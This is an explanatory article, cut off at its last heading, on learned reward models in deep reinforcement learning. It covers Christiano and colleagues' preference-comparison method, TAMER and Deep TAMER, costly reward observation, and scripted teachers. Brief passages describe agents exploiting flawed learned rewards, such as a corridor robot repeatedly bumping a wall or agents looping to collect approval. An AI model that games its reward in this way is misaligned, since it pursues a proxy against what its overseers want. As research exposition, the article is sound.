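# Learned reward models as a way to save human reward queries in deep reinforcement learning

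## Why is it too costly for a person to score every step?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with large neural networks. Its early successes came mostly in games, where the score already provides the reward.

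Many tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a crude formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people who want the task done. A person watching the robot can usually recognise good work, so researchers let a person supply the reward. But scoring every step would take too much of that person's time. Researchers therefore usually fit a reward model, a function based on a limited number of human judgments that scores the rest of the agent's behaviour in the person's place.

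### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

For example, suppose a small cleaning robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging dock on square 5. The state is the square the robot is on, and its two actions are left and right. A step, or transition, is one action together with the change of state that follows. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the dock, which gives 10. An episode is one complete attempt. Here it begins on square 2 and ends when the robot reaches the dock or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

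A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The policy "always go right" takes the robot from square 2 through 3 and 4 to 5, for rewards of −1, −1 and 10, a total of 8. If the robot first moves left to square 1, it needs two more steps and its total is 6. The agent aims to maximize the total, so it should accept the small losses on the way to the dock. Many authors also discount later rewards, so a point now counts slightly more than a point later.

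The standard mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The corridor has ten state-action pairs, and a program could try them all in a moment. An Atari game has so many possible screens that an agent will rarely see the same one twice, and the agent needs millions of steps to learn.

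### Two costs that usually arrive together

Learning a task from human feedback takes both experience and human judgment. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that an agent needs to reach a given accuracy. A reward query is one request to a person for a score, a good/bad label or a comparison, and query complexity is the number of these queries the agent needs.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every step comes with a reward, so the number of steps and the number of rewards are the same. When a person provides the rewards, steps and rewards have different costs. A simulator can run many copies of a game at once, faster than real time, for the price of electricity and hardware, while a person works at one speed and must be paid.

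Exploration and human scoring also teach the agent different things. The corridor robot can learn by exploring alone that going right from square 3 leads to square 4. Only the value of the dock has to come from a person. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses this division. The agent first explores with no reward at all, then asks a human teacher about a small number of state-action pairs. Kong and Yang point out that standard algorithms need more reward observations as the environment's transitions become more complex. A person supplying those rewards would therefore have to score more steps in a more complex environment, although the agent needs a person only to learn which outcomes are good.

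### What it would take to score an Atari game

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps per run. At 15 steps per second, each run contains about 926 hours of play. A person who scored every step would have to watch all of it, which would take 23 weeks of full-time work. The experiments covered seven games, so scoring one run of each would take more than three working years.

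The 926-hour figure is a minimum, because it assumes that the person gives fifteen scores a second. The contractors in these experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, which asked them to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. Shorter clips would not have saved much time. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips nearly as fast as individual states, because a viewer needs time to understand the situation. At 3 seconds per step, scoring every step would take about 41,700 hours, or twenty years of full-time work.

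Christiano and colleagues report that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage then cost about $36, and the computing for one Atari run about $25. At that wage, the 926 hours would cost some $6,700 and the 41,700 hours about $300,000. A training run also took only about a day, so 39 people would have to watch around the clock to keep up with it. Some earlier methods let the agent learn only in episodes where a human trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for games like Atari and prohibitively expensive even for the simplest tasks they tried.

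### Active reinforcement learning: paying to see the reward

The problem has a formal version. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which began as a 2016 workshop paper, change one rule of the ordinary set-up: the agent does not observe its reward unless it pays a query cost c, greater than zero. At every step it now makes two choices, which action to take and whether to pay. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the quantity that the agent tries to maximise as

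total = sum over all steps t of [ r(s_t, a_t) − c · i_t ]

where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for the action taken in the state at step t, and i_t is 1 if the agent paid to see that reward and 0 if it did not.

The first term does not depend on i_t, so rewards that the agent never sees still count. If the robot breaks a vase while nobody is watching, that still counts against it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task is unchanged, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. That paper uses a later, more general framework in which a separate "monitor" controls what the agent observes. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to press a button before any reward becomes visible. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special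 case in which the monitor always shows the reward and imposes no penalty.

How the agent should behave depends on how the query cost c compares with the rewards at stake. If c is tiny, the agent can query every time and use a standard algorithm, and if c is very large, it should never query and should act on its initial beliefs. The decision is harder when c is between these extremes. Schulze and Evans describe a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. The usual theory doesn't account for the £5,000 charge, so it can't be used to decide whether to continue the trial.

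To simplify the problem, Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent receives a reward as soon as it requests one, and that it can ask only about the step it is taking now. They note that no person can give instant rewards to an agent that acts much faster than people do, and an Atari agent is one such agent. Christiano and colleagues drop both assumptions, since their contractors judge recorded clips afterwards.

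### Why one more observation is hard to price

An ideal agent would ask the person for a reward whenever the expected value of the information exceeded c. Computing that value is difficult even in a bandit, a problem with no changing state. In each of n rounds, the agent picks one of K actions (the "arms" of a row of slot machines), each with an unknown average reward.

Suppose arm A has succeeded in 7 of 10 observed tries and arm B in 4 of 10. The agent would still choose A after one more success for B (5 of 11) or one more failure for A (7 of 11). Because no single observation can change the choice, a greedy rule that looks only one observation ahead assigns the next observation zero value, and the agent stops asking. Ten more observations of B might well change the choice, so the greedy rule stops too early.

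If every reward is either a success or a failure, the agent's knowledge consists of two counts for each arm, and dynamic programming can in principle find the best plan by working backwards from the last round. But the number of possible states of knowledge grows as n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms. Krueger and colleagues ran one of their tests with 6 arms and 10,000 rounds, which gives about 10^48 states.

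The usual shortcuts, optimistic methods and Thompson sampling, also fail here because they treat the world they plan in as known. Optimistic methods plan as if uncertain rewards were as high as they plausibly could be. Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and plans for that. In a known world, observing a reward adds no information and only subtracts c from the agent's return, so an agent that follows either rule never asks for a reward and never learns what the rewards are.

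Suppose two arms differ in average reward by a gap g, and each observation carries a fee c. Telling the arms apart takes on the order of 1/g² observations, so the fees total roughly c/g². Committing to the wrong arm for all n rounds loses n·g. These losses are equal when g is the cube root of c/n, and each is then c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). With a million rounds and c = 1, that gap is 0.01 and either choice loses about 10,000 points. Below that gap, risking the wrong arm loses less than paying to identify the better one. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can guarantee regret (the reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start, here with the fees added) that grows more slowly than c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, where observations are free, each try of the worse arm loses only g, and the worst-case loss grows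 as n^(1/2), about 1,000 points for the same million rounds.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that an agent in the bandit problem loses nothing by asking all its questions first and then committing to one action. A round without an observation teaches the agent nothing, so it can postpone every such round to the end. Deciding when to stop asking is still hard.

When an agent moves between states, the value of a query also depends on which states the agent can choose to reach. Every game of chess passes through the opening position, so querying its reward is a waste because no policy can avoid it. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with a chain of states in which the agent has a real choice only at the last one, so only the rewards that follow that choice are worth querying. If the choice comes at the first state instead, every later reward bears on the decision.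 An agent therefore benefits from learning how states connect before it queries any rewards, which it can do because it observes transitions without querying.

Krueger and colleagues tested several heuristics on a chain of ten states, a Y-shaped variant of the same length and a four-by-four grid. On the chain with a high query cost, never asking for a reward did remarkably well. They warn against reading the results as a rigorous evaluation. Their paper is more useful for stating the problem than for solving it in environments as large as Atari games.

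### Amortization

In those small experiments, the agent treats the reward of each state as a separate unknown. It learns nothing about other states from observing the reward in one, so it has to ask the person about each of them. That is manageable for ten states, but Atari games have far too many possible screens, even with a better rule for when to ask.

The solution is to use one judgment to inform many steps. In the bandit that Schur and colleagues study, similar actions have similar rewards, so the agent can skip an expensive observation if it can infer the reward from similar actions that are cheaper to observe. Schulze and Evans make the general point that a human need not provide an action's reward if the agent can predict it.

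A reward model amortizes the cost of human judgments, meaning that developers pay once for a limited set of judgments and use them, through the model, over all later steps. The model computes r-hat, a prediction of the true reward r that the person has in mind. Each query to the person takes seconds of paid time, while computing r-hat takes very little computation. If $36 worth of judgments serves a run of 50 million steps, the human share of the cost is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per step. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a smaller case, in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 70 hours of experience and less than one hour of a person's time.

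This raises two questions. The first is how the saving is possible, since r-hat has to be right about millions of steps that nobody judged, and a few thousand judgments may not contain enough information for that. The second is what errors r-hat introduces, since the agent now maximises r-hat and has no access to r. Suppose r-hat is correct everywhere in the corridor except at the left-hand wall, where it predicts +2 each time the robot bumps into it. Although the dock is three steps away, a robot that maximises r-hat will step left and bump into the wall until the episode ends. Its predicted total is 37, but its true total is −20.

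## How does a learned reward model stand in for the person?

A model fitted to human judgments can replace the person at different points in the learning process. In TAMER, a method from 2008, the model predicts how much a person would approve of each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the model supplies a reward at every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. This difference affects how closely a person has to watch and how much experience the agent needs.

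### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) so that people with no technical training could teach an agent. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. TAMER trains a model on these signals using supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. The model, H-hat(s, a), predicts the signal the trainer would give if the agent took action a in state s.

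At each step the agent runs through a short loop:

1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal, h, since the last step.
2. If so, it compares h with the signal that H-hat predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It computes H-hat for every action available in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the trainer gives no feedback, the agent leaves the model unchanged. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent already performs well enough, so silence does not mean a neutral judgment.

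Knox and Stone first tested the method on Tetris, a game in which the player stacks falling pieces to fill complete rows, which then disappear. The agent describes the board with 22 numbers, or features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). H-hat is a weighted sum of the changes that a placement makes to these features. After a signal h, each weight moves by

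change in weight = α × (h − predicted signal) × (change in the feature)

where α is a small fixed number. Suppose that all weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent places a piece that leaves two new holes. The model predicts 0, the trainer disapproves (h = −1), and the weight for holes moves from 0 to −0.2. From then on, a placement that would add three holes has 0.6 taken off its predicted signal, even on a board that the trainer has never seen. One keypress now affects every later placement that would change the number of holes.

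The agent maximises only the next predicted signal, without planning further ahead. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences when approving of it. In the five-square corridor, a step left and a step right from square 3 both earn a true reward of −1, so an agent that compared only those two numbers could not choose between them. A trainer who can see the dock on square 5 will approve of right and disapprove of left, which is enough for the robot to choose correctly.

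H-hat predicts the trainer's signals, not the true reward r. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that these signals already define a policy, so running a full reinforcement learning algorithm on them would be unnecessary computation. The agent behaves as the trainer wants if H-hat ranks the actions correctly in each state, even if its predicted values are inaccurate.

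The agent usually needs no separate rule for exploration. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This works less well when there is a good action the trainer does not know about.

TAMER never sends the person a reward query. The trainer decides when to signal and has to watch throughout, including during the many steps that get no signal. The model reduces the number of signals the trainer has to give, but not the time they must spend watching during training. The trainer saves time only by stopping, after which the agent acts on H-hat alone.

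### Signals that arrive late

The Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement before the next one. In faster tasks, the trainer's keypress arrives several steps after the action that prompted it. Knox and Stone assume that each keypress refers to one earlier step, and they divide the credit among recent steps according to the probability that each was the target. They also assume that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds.

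In their second test task, Mountain Car, a new step begins about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows:

| When the step took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the keypress | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 25% |
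| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 37.5% |

The agent compares the signal with the average of its predictions for these steps, weighted by each step's credit. Steps with more credit have more influence on how the model changes.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone reported each person's third run, after two for practice. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared about 66 rows per game on average. An untrained agent that places pieces at random clears almost none. The closest competitor among earlier programs that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 rows.

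Other programs did far better than TAMER when given enough games. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 rows per game after 3,000. In the 2008 paper, Knox and Stone suspect that the constant step size α limited their agent's performance, or that a weighted sum of features is too simple to capture a person's approval. TAMER learned quickly but stopped improving early, which can still be a good tradeoff when each failed attempt damages a robot or loses money.

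Trainers gave more feedback with each game until the third, then much less, although the games stayed about the same length. Most trainers had quit by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent to play any better. From the sixth game on, most agents played unsupervised with a fixed policy.

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent loses one point for every step. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 episodes each. The first run was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

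On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode Sarsa agent for the first five episodes, then roughly matched it. Over a whole run, they lost fewer points than either Sarsa agent. The trainer mattered a good deal. Agents with the five best trainers beat both Sarsa agents throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

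### Deep TAMER

The Tetris agent depended on features that researchers chose by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that works directly from the screen. It was tested on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a figure, releases the ball and can then spin it once on its way to the pins.

Two consecutive screen images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a model to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers, using recordings of random play that needed no human feedback. During the session with the trainer, the agent had to fit only the small remaining part, two layers of 16 units with one output for each of the game's four actions.

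Deep TAMER also reused feedback by storing every signal and updating the model from this store every 10 steps, whereas the original TAMER learned from each signal once. Trainers sent a new signal only about every 25 steps, so the model could keep improving between signals.

Warnell and colleagues also had to revise the assumption about feedback delays. Trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit evenly over a window that reached back 4 seconds. A narrower curve from the earlier TAMER work, with an average delay of about 0.6 seconds, gave worse results.

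Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. At about 20 steps per second, that is roughly 18,000 steps, during which trainers typically gave about 1,000 signals. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers.

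Several standard deep reinforcement learning methods had trained for days on this game and scored only between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270, probably because the game gives rewards so rarely. The original TAMER, with its weighted sum, also failed to learn a useful policy from the screen images.

These results come from one game, Bowling, and nine trainers. Because human feedback is hard to collect in quantity, Warnell and colleagues chose most of the settings by intuition and did not test alternatives. Bowling also suits the method well, since each throw depends on a few decisions and the trainer sees the result within seconds. Still, the results show that people can train an agent to play better than they do, as long as they can recognise a good throw.

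### Using approval as a reward

An agent that looks only at the next signal depends on the trainer to know which action is right, while one that plans ahead could work out the actions itself once it knew the trainer's goal. Knox and Stone tried this in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) by using a learned model of the trainer's signals as the reward in a reinforcement learning problem.

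The robot had to find its way through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 actions. A discount factor, γ, reduced the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. A reward 19 steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value when γ = 0.7 and more than four-fifths when γ = 0.99.

Earlier researchers had almost always made their agents short-sighted, and Knox and Stone traced this to trainers' tendency to give more approval than disapproval. An agent that adds up predicted approval may then find a loop of moves with a positive total and repeat it forever. If reaching the goal ends the episode, doing so also ends the approval, so the agent avoids the goal. In a previous experiment by Knox and Stone, two-thirds of the trainers had created at least one such loop.

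Knox and Stone solved this by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, without ending the task. The robot no longer lost future approval by reaching the goal, and far-sighted agents learned successfully. Knox and Stone then started the successfully trained agents from each of ten squares that were not on the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent with γ below 0.9 did. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was as well as how to get there, although they may also have seen more of the off-route squares during training.

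With only 30 squares, the program could update the value of every square about 40 times per step. That isn't feasible in larger environments, so Knox and Stone also tested a version that mostly updated squares near the robot's current position. On average, these agents took 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated every square. Squares the robot had already visited gained value from approval while distant squares stayed at zero, so the robot favored the squares it had visited.

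### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano and colleagues also gave the learned model's output to a reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward, but they collected a different type of judgment. Instead of approving or disapproving, a person compares two clips and picks the better one. The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total of r-hat.
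2. A program selects pairs of short clips, or segments, from recordings of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person for comparison.
3. Supervised learning fits r-hat to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes are asynchronous, so the agent takes its next step using the current r-hat instead of waiting for an answer. Later answers update r-hat as the agent continues.

The contractors who made most of the comparisons received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes. They then chose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by what they saw. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not tell, and the program discarded the "can't tell" answers.

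To turn comparisons into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise contests. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, since the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Here, the total predicted reward of a clip takes the place of the rating:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

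where R1 and R2 are the sums of r-hat over the steps of clip 1 and clip 2. Training adjusts r-hat to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[ μ1 · log P(person prefers clip 1) + μ2 · log P(person prefers clip 2) ]

If the person picks clip 1, μ1 is 1 and μ2 is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose clip 1 shows the corridor robot moving from square 3 to square 4 and then to the dock, and clip 2 shows it moving from square 3 to square 2 and then to square 1. Early in training, r-hat gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more.

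When the person picks clip 1, training raises r-hat for the steps in clip 1 and lowers it for the steps in clip 2. It pushes r-hat up equally for both steps in clip 1, because only their total enters the formula, so this pair alone cannot show whether the person liked the arrival at the dock or the earlier move to square 4. Another comparison can show which, for example if clip 1 also beats a clip in which the robot moves from square 3 to square 4 and back. The move from 3 to 4 appears in both clips and cancels out, so the whole adjustment goes to the final moves.

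Because of the same cancellation, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to r-hat at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted probability stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread.

In a task with a natural end, the reward's zero point can change the best policy. If every step in the corridor had a large positive reward, the robot would do best to stay away from the dock and keep collecting reward, like the agents Knox and Stone described that loop to collect approval. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for a different reason. If an episode stops whenever a robot falls over, the ending itself gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted all of that information to come from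 people. Removing the endings also prevented the agent from gaining or losing reward by cutting an episode short.

### How long a clip should be

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) in the robotics tasks and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in Atari. Christiano and colleagues also tried single-step clips in the robotics tasks. The agents performed much worse with the same number of labels, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons.

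Longer clips generally helped more per clip but less per frame. One likely reason is that a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, however long they are. Longer clips give the viewer more context, which makes the choice easier, but that information then has to be spread over more steps.

The viewer's time also affects the choice of clip length. Very short clips saved almost no time, but for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

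"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave more consistent answers that way. It also tests this choice with computer-generated answers, which removes human inconsistency. In the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model, r-hat, to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals vary so widely in size. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

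### Allowing for mistakes

The basic formula works badly when people make careless mistakes. Suppose the totals of two clips differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key. The formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10, so a single slip could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

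0.9 × P + 0.05

The probability of any answer can now never fall below 5%, and the loss from one mistake cannot exceed about 3.

The model can also be wrong, especially about behaviour that few comparisons cover. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used their average as r-hat. Where the predictors disagreed about which clip a person would prefer, the comparisons collected so far were not enough to determine the answer. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the person those with the most disagreement, although in some tasks this selection made the results worse.

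People answered more questions early in training than later. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent that acted at random. After T steps, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it fell to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. A reasonable r-hat early on keeps the agent from learning a bad policy that it cannot later shake off. But a better agent reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and r-hat needs new labels for those, as Christiano and colleagues saw when agents that received all their labels at the start learned odd behaviour in Pong. With real people the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

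The agent's learning algorithm has to work even though r-hat keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. These methods repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that increases expected reward.

### Results on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where simulated robots had to run, swim or balance. Each task came with a true reward, which the researchers used to measure the agent's performance. They compared three sources of reward: people, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the true reward itself. In the first two cases, they hid the true reward from the agent.

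With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because r-hat assigned reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which makes learning easier. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

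On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked clearly better than the program's. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a useful hint. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

The results from human labels are weaker evidence than the rest. Each comes from a single run, while the other curves average five, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

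### Results on Atari games and new behaviours

In the seven Atari games, the agent saw the screen with the score blacked out, and people supplied 5,500 labels per game. On most games, the human labels worked as well as the same number of the program's labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling may have caused the shortfall.

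On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels from the program were enough for agents to match or nearly match the performance of agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with the program's labels eventually came near that performance but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached it.

With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post by three of the researchers (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), says that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper's account of Breakout is less negative, with reported scores of 20 with the program's labels and 50 when there were enough of them.

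In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, but an agent driving at random hardly ever passes one, so a standard algorithm rarely receives a reward. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, which gave the agent a useful signal early in training.

Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 queries, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves and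 had no score for measuring success, so the evidence consists of videos.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later combined comparisons with demonstrations by experts and trained agents on nine Atari games.

### Direct guidance and learned reward

In TAMER, the agent can gain only as much experience as the trainer has time to watch, and it has to act at a speed the trainer can follow. An Atari run as long as those of Christiano and colleagues would take a trainer months of full-time work. In their 2017 method, the agent runs unattended in a fast simulator, and people see less than 1% of its steps.

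But that method needs a simulator, and Warnell and colleagues estimated that it takes about 10 million steps during the period of human feedback, which requires powerful hardware. Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop without a simulator. A physical robot cannot easily collect millions of steps because it moves in real time and wears out. Bowling was not among the seven games Christiano and colleagues tested, so the published scores do not show which method makes better use of an hour of human time.

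The two methods also require the person to know different things. A TAMER trainer has to recognise a good action soon after it happens, although the long delay window in Bowling let trainers wait for the result. In the 2017 method, a person only has to recognise which of two clips is better. The reinforcement learning algorithm finds the actions that produce the preferred behaviour, and it can discover a way of doing the task that the person would not have thought of.

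Errors in the model also affect the two types of agent differently. Suppose a TAMER model wrongly predicts strong approval for bumping into the left-hand wall. The corridor robot starts on square 2, where the model correctly favours moving right, so it never reaches the wall and the error does no harm. The same mistake in r-hat drew the robot to the wall in the earlier example, because a reinforcement learning algorithm counts rewards several steps ahead.

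## What share of the agent's steps does a person actually judge?

Christiano and colleagues write in the summary of their 2017 paper that people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with its environment. This is true of their main Atari experiments, though how far below 1% the share falls depends on what counts as feedback. In some of their other experiments, the share exceeds 1%.

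### Steps shown and answers given

In each Atari run, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, and each clip contained 25 steps. They therefore saw at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps

out of 50 million, or 0.55%. The true figure may be a little lower, since clips can overlap.

A person gave one answer for each pair of clips, rather than judging each of those 275,000 steps. The run used one answer for about every 9,100 steps, or 0.011% as many answers as steps.

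The two percentages measure the reduction against different kinds of supervision. Watching the whole run at normal speed would take a person 926 hours, while the clips add up to about 5 hours, a reduction by a factor of about 180. Judging every step would take 50 million answers instead of 5,500, a reduction by a factor of about 9,100. In their conclusion, Christiano and colleagues put the reduction at "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 1,000. They show no calculation for this figure, but it lies between the other two, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale.

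Both percentages are averages over a run. The first 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the labelling rate then fell to about half its initial value after 5 million steps and a third after 10 million. If the other 5,000 comparisons followed this schedule, people saw about 2% of the agent's steps at the start of training and 0.2% at the end.

The reward model was trained on each answer many times. Training cycled through the latest 3,000 labels, processing about one label for every ten steps the agent took. Over 50 million steps, that comes to about 5 million labels processed, or about 900 updates for each answer.

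### Shorter runs

In the MuJoCo robotics tasks, people made 700 comparisons between pairs of clips, each 15 to 60 steps long, so they saw between 21,000 and 84,000 steps. That is less than 1% of the run only if the run lasts more than 2.1 million steps with the shortest clips, or 8.4 million with the longest. If the run lasted about 10 million steps, as Warnell and colleagues estimated, people saw 0.2% to 0.8% of it and gave about one answer per 14,000 steps. In the runs with 1,400 scripted labels, the share would be twice as high, exceeding 1% with the longest clips.

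The clearest exception is the Enduro agent that learned to stay level with other cars. It used about 1,300 comparisons, which contain 65,000 steps, and "4 million frames of interaction with the environment". If each frame is an agent step, people saw 1.6% of the run. If the frames are raw video frames, the agent took only a million steps, because the Atari agents repeat each action for four frames, and people saw 6.5%. The lower figure is more likely, because Christiano and colleagues state their labelling schedule in frames and Ibarz and colleagues state the same schedule in agent steps.

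The Enduro run used human comparisons at a typical rate. On the standard schedule, an ordinary Atari run would have used about 1,800 comparisons by its four-millionth step. The Enduro run ended while requests were still frequent, whereas an ordinary run's average rate falls over the next 46 million steps.

For the backflip, the share is also slightly above 1%. Its 900 comparisons, each of two 1.5-second clips, amount to 45 minutes of footage, compared with the 70 hours of experience OpenAI reported.

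### Labour and computing

An Atari run costs $36 for five hours of human judgments and $25 for computing. These costs are already close, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of queries further brings diminishing returns. Halving the labels would lower the total from $61 to $43, and even with free labels the $25 for computing would remain.

That conclusion depends on the wage. If a task needed a specialist at $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, twenty times the computing bill, and asking fewer questions would be well worth the effort.

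### Scripted teachers

Many published label counts include no human labels, because researchers often replace the person with a scripted teacher, such as the program that answered from the true reward in the 2017 experiments. A scripted teacher answers immediately, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, call real human input ideal but too slow for testing many algorithms. They also consider a teacher that never errs unrealistic. Their benchmark therefore adds one fault at a time:

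- The teacher answers at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often gets close pairs wrong.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference.
- It gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning.
- It calls two clips equal if their totals are close.
- It skips a pair if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

Wrong answers often led to poor performance, both for an updated version of the 2017 method and for PEBBLE, a newer method described below. Ties and skipped pairs did not. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, agents did better when the teacher declared ties or skipped pairs than when it always picked a winner.

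Researchers who use a scripted teacher also have little reason to limit the number of queries. At 4 seconds per answer, a person would need about 56 hours to judge 50,000 comparisons, while a program needs very little time. A method that requires that many labels can look successful in a paper but be impractical with people.

### Adding demonstrations
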